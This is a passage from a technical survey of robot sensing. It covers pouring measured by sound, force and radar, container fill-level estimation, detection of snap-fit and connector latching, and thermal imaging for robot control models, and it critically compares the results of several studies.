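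Wang and colleagues trained one policy on the simulated images, joint readings and generated sound, and another without the sound. Neither policy used data from a real robot. They tested both on a real arm with a microphone near its gripper, with twelve pours for each of eight combinations of liquid and containers. The error is the difference between the amount poured and the amount requested, divided by the amount requested, so 0.50 means the pour was off by half the requested amount.

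| Liquid and containers | Vision only | Vision and sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque** | | |
| Water, white cup to red cup | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Coffee, metal thermos to paper cup | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sake, carafe to sake cup | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Water, metal thermos to metal mug | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| **Translucent** | | |
| Water, white cup to plastic cup | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Juice, bottle to plastic cup | 0.46 | 0.38 |
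| Cola, can to plastic cup | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Juice, bottle to glass mug | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Sound reduced the error by about 30% for the opaque containers and 15% for the translucent ones, which suggests that it helps most where the camera provides the least information. Each row covers twelve pours with a wide spread, so chance could explain much of the difference in any single row. But the error was lower with sound in all eight rows, which would happen only about once in 256 times if sound made no difference.

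The errors are still large. With sound, they average 0.39 for opaque containers, so a robot asked for 200 ml would typically miss by 78 ml. The test also measures only how much liquid leaves the bottle, so it does not show how well the policy can stop at a given height. Wang and colleagues say that results are worse with much larger or irregular containers. Sound helped least with cola, perhaps partly because foam could weaken the resonance or change where the air column ends, but twelve pours are too few to tell.

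*Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) tests whether a robot can stop pouring at a stated level in an opaque container. Its system, HEAR, succeeded in 51% of attempts, against 31% for a vision-language-action model that received the sound as a picture of its waveform. The task is hard because successive moments of a pour sound very similar, and the useful information is in the slow change between them. HEAR has one component that accumulates the sound over time and another that predicts how it will develop.

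### Pouring a set amount

A recipe that calls for 200 g of water specifies a weight rather than a fill height, so weight is the right signal, but a camera can miss it. *FlowVLA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that during a steady pour, the images and the arm's position hardly change while the poured mass keeps growing, so they give little indication of when to stop.

Their robot estimates the mass from a history of wrist forces, joint positions and images. A single force reading would not be enough, because it mixes the weight of the liquid with the arm's own inertia and vibration. A second estimator predicts how much more will run out while the robot brings the pot upright. The robot begins to tilt the pot back when

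M + T ≥ g,

where M is the estimated mass already poured, T is the predicted remainder and g is the target.

Yang and colleagues had a robot pour 100, 200 or 300 g of water from a coffee pot. Its average error was 13.1 g, smaller than that of any VLA they compared it with. In 53.7% of attempts, it completed the whole task, from grasping the pot to putting it down, and poured within 10% of the target amount. They trained its model on 758 demonstrations of pouring water from a coffee pot, and trained separate models for a kettle, a soy sauce dispenser and an oil dispenser.

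*RoboCAP* (Hu, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) achieved a smaller error on a narrower task by sensing the contents through the container wall. Electrodes on the gripper's fingers measure capacitance, the ability to hold electric charge, which changes as the contents move away. The sensors reach about 2 cm and work whether or not the wall is opaque. For targets between 50 and 125 g, the average error was 3.2 g across water, vinegar, oil, rice and lentils, and below 3 g for the liquids. But the robot had to be told which substance it was pouring, and every pour came from the same type of plastic cup, filled with 150 g.

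In these trials the liquids flowed at 50 to 60 g per second. The video model in the previous section was off by an average of one second when it estimated when to stop pouring. At these flow rates, an error that size could mean missing a 200 g target by a quarter.

Thick liquids, on which PouringNet failed, may require a trial pour. In *FORM* (2026), a robot first pours some glycerol to estimate its viscosity, then uses simulated pours to choose the tilt angle for each target volume. For each of six targets between 60 and 160 ml, the average of five pours was within 3.8 ml of the target, though individual pours may have missed by more. The method tracks the liquid's surface in the receiving cup by colour, so a camera must be able to see that surface.

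Radar can measure the level directly if the sensor is above an open cup. *RadarEye* (Deng and Chen, 2026) uses wavelengths of a few millimetres, at which clear water is effectively opaque. The falling stream, the bottle and the gripper also reflect the signal, sometimes more strongly than the water does. The system therefore picks the reflection that moves smoothly over time, as a rising surface should, rather than the strongest one at each moment. Its median error was 0.12 cm with still water and 0.35 cm during a pour, compared with 2.1 cm for a depth camera and 4.3 cm for an ultrasound sensor.

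The ultrasound comparison is doubtful. Deng and Chen attribute the sensor's nearly flat readings to sound passing through the water and bouncing off the bottom of the cup. But a water surface reflects almost all airborne sound, so the sensor or its placement was probably unsuitable. The comparison with the camera is more informative, although all these tests used water in a controlled setting.

### Containers that are already full

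A carton standing in a fridge makes no pouring sound, so a robot needs another way to tell how full it is. One option is to lift it. *PanoTac* (2026) describes a fingertip sensor that distinguishes full bottles from empty ones when the robot lifts them. *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (Kichler, Bagon and Sheinin, 2025) describes a way to determine fill level without touching the container.

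Kichler and colleagues play a sound from a nearby speaker, which makes the container vibrate slightly, and shine laser points on its surface. Each point produces a grainy pattern called speckle, which shifts when the surface tilts slightly. An out-of-focus camera records the shifts at 5,100 frames a second. Liquid adds mass to the container and lowers its resonant frequencies, whereas the resonant frequency of the air in a mug rises as the mug fills. In an ordinary can or carton many resonances overlap, and they trained a network to interpret them. The network chooses one of six fill levels, from empty to full in steps of 20%.

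| Test | Correct level | Average error, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Containers from training, speaker in a new position | 98% | 1% |
| Containers from training, supermarket noise | 92% | 4% |
| New items of a familiar type | 79% | 9% |
| New items, supermarket noise | 59% | 16% |

Guessing would give an average error of about 30%. The third row shows the main weakness: two cans from the same six-pack can resonate differently even when both are empty. The average error of 9% includes the 79% of answers that were exactly right, so the wrong ones must have been off by about 40% of capacity on average, enough to confuse a nearly empty can with a half-full one.

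The study tested only container types that were in the training data. Vacuum flasks are difficult because their double walls hide most of the change. Glass and polished metal may need a small sticker before the laser produces a usable pattern. The beams are also unsafe to look into directly, which matters for a robot working near people.

The CORSMAL benchmark uses ordinary microphones and cameras for the related problem of estimating a container's weight before a person hands it to a robot. In *The CORSMAL benchmark for the prediction of the properties of containers*, Xompero, Donaher and colleagues (2022) collected 1,140 recordings of 12 people handling 15 cups, glasses and food boxes. Each container was empty, half full or 90% full, and the contents were water, rice or pasta. People poured the contents into the cups and glasses, and shook the boxes, which were already filled.

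The scores are F1 scores, which combine how often a method's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The best method for identifying the contents scored 97%, and the best for estimating the fill level scored 81%. (The paper's abstract swaps these two scores.) Both methods used only sound. A method that added video to the sound scored 80% on fill level, so the cameras contributed little. A vision-only method reached 47% with its best camera, compared with 38% for guessing. It used a small network to judge a single frame, and a current video model would probably do better on the transparent glasses, but it would not have that advantage with the boxes. The boxes were also the hardest containers to judge by sound. The best fill-level method scored 65% and 75% on the two test boxes, and between 78% and 89% on the cups and glasses.

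Even a correct fill level does not give the weight. Xompero and colleagues calculate the mass of the contents as

mass = fill level × capacity × density.

The type of contents determines the density, but the robot also has to estimate the container's capacity from its appearance. The best method's score for capacity corresponds to an error of about 40%, so a robot might correctly conclude that a box is 90% full of rice and still badly misjudge its weight.

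## Latch engagement: confirming that a snap-fit or connector has locked

A latched plug can look the same as one that has stopped just short, but a robot holding the plug can measure the difference. The latch resists as it bends, then gives way suddenly with a click, and once closed it resists a pull. A robot can try to detect the moment the latch closes, or pull on the plug afterwards to test whether it holds.

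### How a snap-fit locks

A snap-fit is a joint in which a flexible part bends to get past an obstacle and then springs back behind it. Pen caps, bottle lids and the tongue on a network plug work this way. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (Kumar, S and colleagues, 2025) describes how the flexible part stores energy as it bends, releases it in a sudden snap, and settles into its locked position.

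The forces depend on the shape of the parts. Suppose that it takes a sideways force P to bend the tongue far enough to clear the lip, and that the tongue's front face slopes at an angle α to the direction of insertion. If μ is the coefficient of friction between tongue and lip, the push required is

F = P(μ + tan α)/(1 − μ tan α).

The same formula gives the pull needed to remove the plug, with α as the slope of the tongue's back face. With P at 10 newtons and μ at 0.3, a front slope of 30° requires a push of about 11 newtons, and a back slope of 45° requires a pull of about 19 newtons. As the back face gets steeper, the denominator shrinks, and it reaches zero at about 73°. Beyond that angle, no pull will slide the tongue back over the lip, so the plug comes out only if somebody presses the tongue down or something breaks. Network plugs have steep back faces for this reason.

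Only friction and the pressure of the electrical contacts hold an unlatched plug in its socket. Its position may differ from that of a latched plug by only a fraction of a millimetre, but it may withstand many newtons less pull.

The snap produces several signals. The insertion force rises as the tongue bends and drops when the tongue clears the lip. The arm is still pushing, so it lurches forward until the plug meets the end of the socket, and the force rises again. If the arm is *back-drivable*, meaning that an outside push can move its joints, the lurch also causes a brief spike in joint speeds. The tongue's impact on the housing produces a click and a short vibration.

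### Seven signals compared

Kumar and colleagues measured these traces in about 500 insertions by a Franka Research 3 arm. The parts included bottle lids, pen caps, a USB-C cable, an emergency-stop button, a spectacle lens and several 3D-printed shapes. The arm pushed each part in a straight line at 20 to 100 mm per second until it snapped in or the attempt failed, for example because the part jammed or broke. People then marked the moment of each snap in the recordings.

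The researchers trained the same kind of small neural network on each signal in turn. Its job was to decide whether a short stretch of the recording, called a window, contained a snap. *Precision* is the share of reported snaps that were real, and *recall* is the share of real snaps that the network reported. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A network that predicts a snap in every window has low precision, and one that detects only the most obvious snaps has low recall, so neither gets a high F1.

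| Signal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Force along the direction of insertion | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Joint torque | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Acceleration of the gripper | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Contact microphone | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Pressure at the fingertips | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Sideways force | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The top three scores are too close to tell which signal is best. Joint velocity has a practical advantage because robot arms already measure it, while most of the other signals need an extra sensor.

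The microphone's low score is surprising, since people rely on hearing the click. Kumar and colleagues found that a microphone mounted between the gripper and the parts picked up the snaps consistently, while one on the gripper's body often did not. The recording rate may have mattered more than the mounting position. The microphones respond to frequencies from 20 to 20,000 Hz, but the team sampled every sensor 100 times a second, which is too slow to represent anything above 50 Hz. Most of a click's sound is far above that, so the comparison probably understates how useful sound could be.

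### Detecting the snap while the robot moves

The same networks became unreliable when they had to work live, producing false or late detections. For the comparison, the researchers had cut the data windows by hand so that each snap fell entirely inside one. A working robot can't predict when the snap will come, so it has to check the most recent stretch of data repeatedly, and that stretch may include only the beginning or end of a snap.

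Kumar and colleagues designed SnapNet to detect a snap using the last half-second of velocity readings from every joint. One part of the network picks out sharp spikes, another follows how they develop over time, and a third gives more weight to the joints where the snap shows most clearly. When the team removed any one of these parts, F1 fell to between 0.86 and 0.90.

The full network scored 0.978 on a test set of 450 windows with a snap and 6,600 without. It missed the snap in ten windows and detected one wrongly in ten others. The windows came from recordings, and windows from the same insertion can overlap. If these were split between the training and test sets, the score would be too high.

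In the more informative live tests, SnapNet detected 87 of 90 snaps on the Franka arm, each within 50 milliseconds. It did worst on the USB-C cable, where it detected 13 of 15. On a second arm with more joint friction, it detected 62 of 75 snaps overall but only 8 of 15 with the USB-C cable, because friction absorbs much of the jolt before it reaches the joint readings. If SnapNet were the only completion check for the 100 plugs in the earlier example and detected latches at its USB-C rates, it would wrongly reject 12 of the 90 latched plugs on the Franka and 42 on the other arm.

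It is unclear how many of the ten loose plugs SnapNet would accept. The live tests measured how many real snaps it detected, but not how often it reported a snap that had not happened, so a detector that always reported a snap would have scored 100%. Kumar and colleagues warn that abrupt arm movements can resemble a snap. They recommend using the detector only during the final approach and at no more than 10 mm per second, slower than any insertion they recorded.

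A robot arm that keeps pushing after a spectacle lens snaps into its frame can force the lens out the other side. To prevent this, the robot used the SnapNet detector to recognise the snap, then quickly reduced its stiffness from 2,000 to 100 newtons per metre. It seated the lens in all 15 attempts, with an average peak force of 16 newtons. With constant stiffness, it succeeded in 11 attempts and the peak force averaged 22 newtons. If the detector missed a snap, the arm would stay stiff and the lens would face the same risk as with constant stiffness.

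### Why a click does not prove a lock

A completion check must determine whether the part is locked now. A click is evidence of a momentary event that usually, but not always, leaves it locked. A part with four snaps can click when only three have closed. A breaking tongue also releases energy suddenly, and the jolt may resemble a successful snap. A lens may snap into its frame and continue through it. A plug may also latch properly and then come loose when the robot lets go or moves the cable.

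A robot that relies on detecting a click can also mistake a locked connector for an unlocked one. This can happen if the robot misses the click or is asked to check a cable that somebody else has already plugged in. The robot can't detect that click afterward, but it can still test whether the connector is locked and repeat the test at any time.

Checking the plug's depth as well as the click would remove some of these errors. A jolt while the plug is still at the mouth of the socket is probably a collision, and a plug at full depth with no recorded click should be checked again. But a broken tongue could still produce both a jolt and the right depth.

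### Does reaching the end of the socket prove it?

Many robots judge an insertion by whether the plug has gone in as far as it can. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard strictly, counting an insertion only if the head of the connector reaches its mechanical limit inside the socket, even if the plug looks seated on camera. This precaution is sensible because no VLM in FailBench scored above 0.60 on contact-rich assembly.

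In their system, GPT-6 Astra controls the arm using camera images, forces measured at the wrist and, on one of the two arms, touch sensors in the fingers. Each decision takes several seconds, but contact can change within hundredths of a second, so a faster controller regulates the force between decisions. This controller divides each motion into small steps and drops any step that would push further against something already resisting with more than a set force.

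Under its instructions, the model brings the plug into light contact with the face of the socket and slides it towards the opening with a force limit of 10 newtons. Once the plug has entered, the model raises the limit to 20 newtons, or 25 for larger plugs, and corrects the alignment. If the plug still doesn't look fully inserted, the robot lets go, regrips behind the connector's head and gives a final push.

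The robot tried 15 types of connector ten times each and fully inserted the plug in 136 of the 150 attempts. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the Ethernet plug and in all ten with USB-C. A successful insertion took more than six minutes on average, mostly because the model took so long to respond. Six of the 14 failures involved Micro USB or Mini DisplayPort plugs. Shan and colleagues mention small plugs slipping between the fingers, images too coarse to show where a plug was resting, fingers blocking the cameras, and lost connections to the model.

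How well full insertion indicates that a plug will stay in place depends on the connector. A USB-A plug has no locking tongue, and friction and spring pressure hold it in place, so insertion depth is nearly the only thing to check. An Ethernet plug's tongue should spring up by the time the plug is fully inserted, so full insertion is good evidence that an undamaged plug has latched. But a plug whose tongue has broken off, a common fault in old network cables, can go in just as far and will slide out when tugged.

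The robot also has to recognise when the plug has reached the end of the socket. The force rises and the plug stops moving, but other obstacles produce the same signs. Shan and colleagues describe an HDMI socket with a second metal edge deep inside, hidden from any camera. A slightly off-centre plug catches on this edge about halfway in, and the force rises to its limit and the plug stops, just as it would when fully inserted. A camera image can show the difference if some of the plug's metal is still visible, but not if the robot's fingers are in the way.

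A low force limit can cause a similar error. In one of the team's simulated tasks, a peg had to go 25 mm into a hole and met 15 newtons of resistance after the first 3 mm. GenCHiP, one of the systems they compared, has a model write the whole program before the robot moves. Its programs ended the push at less than 15 newtons, so in three of ten runs the peg entered the hole and stopped about 3 mm deep. In the other seven it never entered. Likewise, if it takes 11 newtons to bend a latch's tongue, a robot that takes 10 newtons of resistance as a sign that it has reached the end of the socket will stop just before the latch closes.

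Force readings affected how Contact Harness completed this task more than how often it succeeded. When GPT-6 Astra could see the readings, Contact Harness inserted the peg in eight of ten runs, and seven of those finished before the final push, while the model was still correcting the alignment. When the readings were hidden, it inserted the peg in seven of ten runs, all of which depended on the final push.

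### Scores based on depth

Other insertion studies also define success mainly by position, even when the robot needs force sensing to achieve it. *ContactDP* (Xing, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to join three industrial connectors with very tight fits. The policy succeeded in 58.7% of attempts with only a camera, and in 97.8% when it also had a force/torque sensor and touch sensors. On the smallest connector, success rose from 40% with the camera alone to 89% with force added and 96% with touch as well. But the procedure that produced the training demonstrations counted a connector as joined once it had passed a set depth, so the policy learned from examples that had never been tested for a lock.

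*GaP* (2026) adds a force condition. Its robot confirms a USB-C insertion when the plug is more than 6 mm deep under a force of 30 newtons, and it succeeded in 121 of 130 attempts on real ports. Checking both force and depth is better than checking depth alone, because a high force with no further movement suggests that the plug has reached a firm stop. The check doesn't measure how well the plug will resist a pull.

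Simulations may leave out the lock. The main insertion task in *WireCraft* (Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a plug modelled on an Ethernet connector, with a latch-shaped feature. The connector is rigid, so the latch cannot bend and spring back, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that it may help a camera-based policy identify which way up the plug is. An attempt succeeds when the tip of the plug is seated in the socket.

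*WireCraft* shows that bringing a plug near its socket is a poor proxy for inserting it. Zhu and colleagues tested each policy 20 times on a real arm. A policy trained only on real demonstrations brought the plug within 2 cm of the socket in at least 80% of attempts but inserted it in only 15%. Adding two kinds of simulated data raised the insertion rate to 80%. The arm had a force/torque sensor, but the researchers did not use its readings.

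*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated USB-C insertion task from *VABAR* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write robot programs. The researchers scored each insertion only as a success or a failure. Each agent wrote a program, received a report on its performance and revised the program twice. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting all reached 100% success on new layouts, compared with 87% for a program written by people. These are strong results for insertion, but success in simulation does not establish that a real plug would resist a pull.

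### Pulling on the plug

A pull test measures retention directly. The robot grips the plug, pulls it away from the socket with a chosen force F and checks whether it comes out. The force has to be strong enough to free an unlatched plug but too weak to damage or release a latched one:

F(unlatched) < F < F(latched).

Suppose friction holds unlatched plugs with up to 8 newtons and the latch holds with 19, as in the example with the 45° back face. A pull of 12 newtons would then remove the unlatched plugs and leave the latched ones in place. But if the electrical contacts hold an unlatched plug with 15 newtons, it would withstand the same pull and be mistaken for a latched one. Plugs also vary, and if the strongest unlatched plugs hold better than the weakest latched ones, any choice of F will misclassify some of them. This could explain why one loose plug in ten survived the tug in the earlier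 example.

A latched plug may still move a fraction of a millimetre when the robot pulls on it, because there is usually some slack between the tongue and the lip. The robot should therefore compare force with distance. A latched plug moves slightly and then resists strongly, while an unlatched one keeps sliding with little change in force. After the pull, even a simple keypoint check can distinguish a plug that came out from one that stayed in, because the plug's position now shows whether the latch had locked.

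The way the robot grips the plug can make a pull test give the wrong result. If its fingers slide along the plug, its joint readings may look as though the plug has come free, and it will reject a good connection. The small plugs that slipped in Contact Harness when pushed would probably slip when pulled too. Touch sensors or a camera aimed at the plug could detect the slip. On an Ethernet plug, the fingers must also stay clear of the release tab, because squeezing it would open the latch. Pulling on the cable instead avoids the tab but strains the joint between cable and plug.

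In one of the runs recorded by Shan and colleagues, the robot opened its gripper, and GPT-6 Astra ended the task after noting that the USB-A plug had stayed in place. This tests retention only against the weight of the cable and any drag from the opening fingers. Friction alone could hold an unlatched Ethernet plug against those forces, and Shan and colleagues do not describe a pull test.

*GaP*'s robot already makes a movement that could provide better data. After an insertion, it pulls the cable out again with a gentle side-to-side wiggle, keeping the sideways force below 20 newtons. It does this to free the plug, not to check the insertion. But a robot that pulled the cable straight out could record the force at which each plug came loose. Measurements from many trials would show whether there is a safe range for F.

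Connector design can make the test unnecessary. Many car connectors have a *connector position assurance* device, a small second clip that slides fully into place only when the main latch has closed, and then keeps the latch from opening by accident. A robot can try to push the clip in and then check its position with a camera, which is easier than inspecting the latch. Ordinary USB and network plugs have no such clip.

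### Checking before the snaps close

Plastic parts with several snaps go together easily but are hard to take apart, so a robot that checks for mistakes only after assembly may have to break a part to correct one. Hayami, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Error Identification and Recovery in Robotic Snap Assembly*, tried to predict failure while the robot could still back out.

The robot pressed a plastic part with four snaps towards its other half and stopped after 6 mm, before a misaligned part would jam. A classifier then used the forces and torques at the wrist to predict whether the assembly would succeed or, if not, which of eight combinations of sideways shift and rotation would cause the failure. If the prediction was uncertain, the robot backed off by 1 mm, nudged the part 2 mm to each side and classified the new forces. This probe tests alignment before the snaps close and does not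 check whether they hold afterwards.

The researchers tested the method on 45 attempts that would succeed and 40 that would fail, using recordings cut off at three different times. An answer counted as correct only if it also named the right kind of misalignment.

| Length of recording | Correct without the probe | Correct with the probe when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 seconds | 74 of 85 | 79 of 85 |
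| 1.9 seconds | 84 of 85 | 84 of 85 |
| 2.0 seconds | 83 of 85 | 85 of 85 |

Waiting another tenth of a second helped more than the probe did. In the shortest recordings, the probe corrected nine answers but made four correct ones wrong. It works better alongside the original force recording than in place of it. Used alone on every attempt, the probe gave 63 correct answers out of 85, identifying 36 of the 40 misaligned parts but only 27 of the 45 good ones. A robot relying on it alone would often back out of an assembly that was going well.

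Knowing the direction of the error also lets the robot correct it. In six trials with misaligned parts, the robot withdrew, shifted the part by 1 mm and 1° in the opposite direction and tried again. All six assemblies then succeeded without breaking the part. The experiments covered only one product and two kinds of deliberate misalignment. A well-aligned part can also have a cracked or missing snap, which the forces before closure may not reveal, so the robot would still have to check for a lock after pressing the parts together.

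## Temperature: telling a hot bottle from a cold one

Two identical water bottles stand on a table, one holding water at about 60 °C and the other at about 20 °C, and a robot is told "Pick the hot water bottle". An ordinary camera cannot show which bottle is hot. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA on colour images alone and another on colour and thermal images, then gave each 50 attempts at picking up the bottle named in the instruction. The colour-only VLA succeeded in 32% of attempts, and the one that also used thermal images succeeded in 78%.

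The colour-only VLA was probably guessing. If the other VLA always chose the right bottle and failed only in handling it, a robot that handled bottles equally well but chose at random would succeed half as often, in 39% of attempts. With a safety filter that stopped the arm from hitting things, the other VLA's success rate rose to 86% and the colour-only VLA's rose to 42%, close to the 43% expected from guessing.

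### Turning heat into a picture

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it gets warmer. Thermal cameras detect this radiation at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, roughly twenty times longer than visible light. In the usual inexpensive type, the radiation warms a grid of tiny detectors and changes their electrical resistance, and the camera converts each resistance into a temperature. In *Towards Autonomous Robotic Electrosurgery via Thermal Imaging*, Riaziat, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked a small camera of this type against a reference surface at 50 °C. Over 100 readings, the average error was 0.86 °C and the largest was 1.4 °C.

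A thermal image has one number per pixel, but the models that control robots learned from photographs, which have three. Most researchers convert thermal images using false colour, which assigns a colour to each temperature. *ThermoAct* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2026) mapped temperatures from 20 to 35 °C onto 256 shades running from dark purple to yellowish white, so each shade covers about 0.06 °C. The cold cans of Coke in its tests were at 15 to 18 °C, below the range of the scale. If the conversion gives everything below 20 °C the darkest shade, the image can show whether a can is cold or warm, but not which of two cold cans is colder.

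Yu and colleagues used their camera's default palette. They did not retrain the image-processing part of the VLA and trained only the part that produces motions. This worked because objects keep their shapes in false colour. A hot bottle only looks brighter, and the VLA learned to connect the word "hot" with bright regions.

### Four robots with thermal cameras

ThermoAct replaces the colour camera that would normally overlook the table with a thermal camera, and keeps a colour camera at the wrist. A VLM uses both images to divide the job into steps, which a VLA carries out. Safe-Night VLA keeps the colour image and adds thermal and depth images.

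*MuseVLA* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats sensors as tools that the model can call as needed. The robot has a colour-and-depth camera, two thermal cameras, a radar and an array of microphones. Given an instruction and a colour image, the model names a sensor and describes the objects to examine. A separate program outlines those objects, and the system paints the sensor's readings over them, leaving the rest of the colour image unchanged. For thermal readings, the colour scale always runs from 0 to 60 °C. The robot can also use radar to find which closed box contains something, and the microphones to find a phone ringing under a pile of clothes. It succeeded in 88% of the radar attempts and 58% of the sound attempts, compared with 21% and 33% for a version with only colour images.

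The fourth system, from *Thermo-VLA* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), controls a two-armed humanoid robot. It mixes thermal information into the network's internal representation of the colour image.

| System | Task | Attempts | Success with thermal data | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThermoAct | Five steps that depend on temperature, such as picking up warm water or an overheated battery | 50 | 82% | 42% |
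| Safe-Night VLA, without depth images | Pick the hot or cold bottle | 50 | 78% | 32% |
| MuseVLA | Put the hot, cold or room-temperature drink in a basket | 24 | 83% | 13% |
| Thermo-VLA | Put the cold bottle on a coaster | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| Thermo-VLA | Put the hot or cold object on a named coaster | 80 | 86% | 45% |

Thermal data helped in every test, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. The last column combines two kinds of comparison. For the first three systems, the researchers trained a separate model without thermal images. For Thermo-VLA, they switched off the thermal signal in a model that had learned to rely on it. The robot still reached and grasped competently but chose the right object about half the time.

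The table also can't show which system is best, because the robots and tasks differ. When Chen and colleagues ran ThermoAct on their humanoid, it moved the cold bottle correctly in only 45% of attempts. But it succeeded in just 10% when told to move the right-hand bottle, which requires no thermal information. It tended to use the same arm whatever the task, so its low scores on that robot are weak evidence of how well it used temperature.

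Thermal images can also clutter a model's input. When Liu and colleagues gave their model full heat maps from every sensor, it succeeded in 42% of thermal attempts. Supplying only the relevant sensor's map raised this to 71%, and painting the readings on the relevant objects raised it to 83%. Across all three kinds of task, the model given every map usually picked out the right object but often failed to handle it properly.

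Objects near room temperature are hard to find in a thermal image because they blend into the background. When Yu and colleagues darkened the colour images to imitate night, the success rate with colour and thermal images fell from 78% to 10%. They attribute part of the difficulty to the cold bottle, which was close to room temperature. Adding depth images, which show the bottle's shape whatever its temperature, raised the success rate to 56%.

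### Does false colour hide the temperature?

Chen and colleagues object to treating a thermal image as one more photograph. Cold objects, hot objects and the robot's own warm parts all appear in it together, and a network trained on photographs has no particular reason to separate them. Thermo-VLA therefore measures everything against the background. It estimates the background's brightness b from patches near the top of the thermal image, then shifts the brightness x of each pixel so that the background takes a fixed value μ:

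k = x − b + μ.

After limiting k to the range from 0 to the maximum brightness I, it makes two grey images:

cold image = I × min(k, μ)/μ

hot image = I × (I − max(k, μ))/(I − μ).

The background is white in both images. Anything colder than the background is dark in the first image, and anything hotter is dark in the second. The network converts both images into the same internal format as the colour image and adds them to it, with weights that depend on the instruction.

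This design did best when the target was the unheated object. In one task, the robot had to remove the cage containing a simulated dead mouse, which gave off no heat. Thermo-VLA succeeded in all 20 attempts, while a general VLA that received the thermal image as an extra picture succeeded in 55% and sometimes grabbed the warm object instead.

But abandoning false colour accounted for less than half of the advantage. The way a model combines thermal and colour images seems to matter more than the palette. When Chen and colleagues put the false-colour image back and kept the rest of the design, success fell by 0 to 8 percentage points across five tests. On the hardest of these, which used a smaller mouse, removing the instruction-dependent mixing lowered success from 85% to 60%.

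Chen and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they swapped the temperatures of familiar drinks, so that milk was hot in training but cold in the test, and cola was cold in training but warm in the test. The general VLA's success fell from 85% to 10%, far below what guessing between two objects would give. It had apparently learned to use the type of drink as a proxy for temperature. Thermo-VLA fell from 86% to 60%, so it too relied partly on appearance.

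VLMs can make a similar mistake. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them on thermal images and found that two sometimes ignored the picture and answered 37 °C, body temperature. Others read the colours fairly well. Gemini 3 Pro estimated the temperature at marked points with an average error of 1.9 °C, compared with 2.7 °C for people, and extra training reduced a smaller model's error from 2.9 to about 1.6 °C. Some VLMs can therefore read false colour, but a robot has no reason to estimate temperature from colour when the camera can supply the number.

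### Why a shiny kettle looks cool

The camera's temperature reading can be badly wrong, because surfaces at the same temperature do not all radiate equally. A surface's *emissivity*, ε, is the radiation it gives off as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would at the same temperature. FLIR's *How Does Emissivity Affect Thermal Imaging?*, a guide from a maker of thermal cameras, lists emissivities of about 0.98 for skin and water, around 0.90 for most matt paints, and usually below 0.10 for highly polished metal. Polished metal acts as a mirror, so a camera pointed at it mainly detects radiation from the rest of the room.

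Consider a shiny kettle at 90 °C with an emissivity of 0.1, in a room at 21 °C. By the fourth-power law, a surface at absolute temperature T emits εσT⁴ per square metre, where σ is a constant. It also reflects the fraction 1 − ε of the radiation reaching it from the room, which amounts to (1 − ε)σTᵣ⁴ if everything around it is at temperature Tᵣ. A camera that assumes an emissivity of 1 attributes the whole sum to a perfect emitter at some apparent temperature Tₐ. The constant σ cancels, leaving

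Tₐ⁴ = εT⁴ + (1 − ε)Tᵣ⁴.

In kelvins, the kettle is at 363 and the room at 294, so

Tₐ = (0.1 × 363⁴ + 0.9 × 294⁴)^¼ ≈ 303 K,

or about 30 °C. This is an approximation, because the fourth-power law adds up radiation at all wavelengths and the camera detects only a band of them. Repeating the calculation with Planck's law, which gives the radiation at each wavelength, changes the answer by less than half a degree at 10 micrometres. The calculation also ignores the air between kettle and camera, which matters little across a kitchen table.

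An error of 60 °C could lead a robot to choose the wrong object. A matt-painted mug at 40 °C, with an emissivity of 0.9, would look like 38 °C, so a robot asked for the hotter of the two objects would take the mug. The bottles in the Safe-Night VLA test avoid this problem because they are identical, so the hotter one looks hotter whatever their emissivity.

Correcting the reading requires knowing the emissivity, which is hard to know precisely enough for shiny metal. Klingspon, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection*, identify materials in an ordinary photograph and look up an emissivity for each. Their table lists polished metal at 0.15 ± 0.10. With the kettle's apparent temperature of 30 °C, an emissivity of 0.25 would imply a true temperature of 54 °C, and one of 0.05 would imply 133 °C. A simpler remedy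 is to stick tape with a known emissivity on the object, so that a robot could aim its camera at the tape. *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing* describes using such tape to calibrate a camera.

### Behind glass and under the surface

Glass transmits visible light but absorbs thermal infrared, because the bonds between its silicon and oxygen atoms vibrate at frequencies in that range. Pyrex 5 mm thick is already opaque at a wavelength of about 2.7 micrometres, according to *Anodic bonding of mid-infrared transparent germanate glasses*, and thermal cameras only begin to work at 8 micrometres. A thermal camera pointed at a glass jug therefore measures the temperature of the glass rather than that of the contents.

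In *Infrared Thermography for Monitoring of Freeze Drying Processes*, experimenters poured olive oil at 50 °C onto water at 3 °C in two small containers, one with a germanium window facing the infrared camera and the other with a glass window. The camera recorded a large temperature difference between the oil and the water through the germanium, which transmits thermal infrared. The difference it recorded through the glass was much smaller, and it could not measure the temperature inside accurately.

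Yu and colleagues placed a mirror so that one box looked like two to an ordinary camera. Because glass is opaque to thermal cameras, the mirror appeared in the thermal image as a plain surface near room temperature. The VLA with colour and thermal images headed for the real box in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 for the colour-only version.

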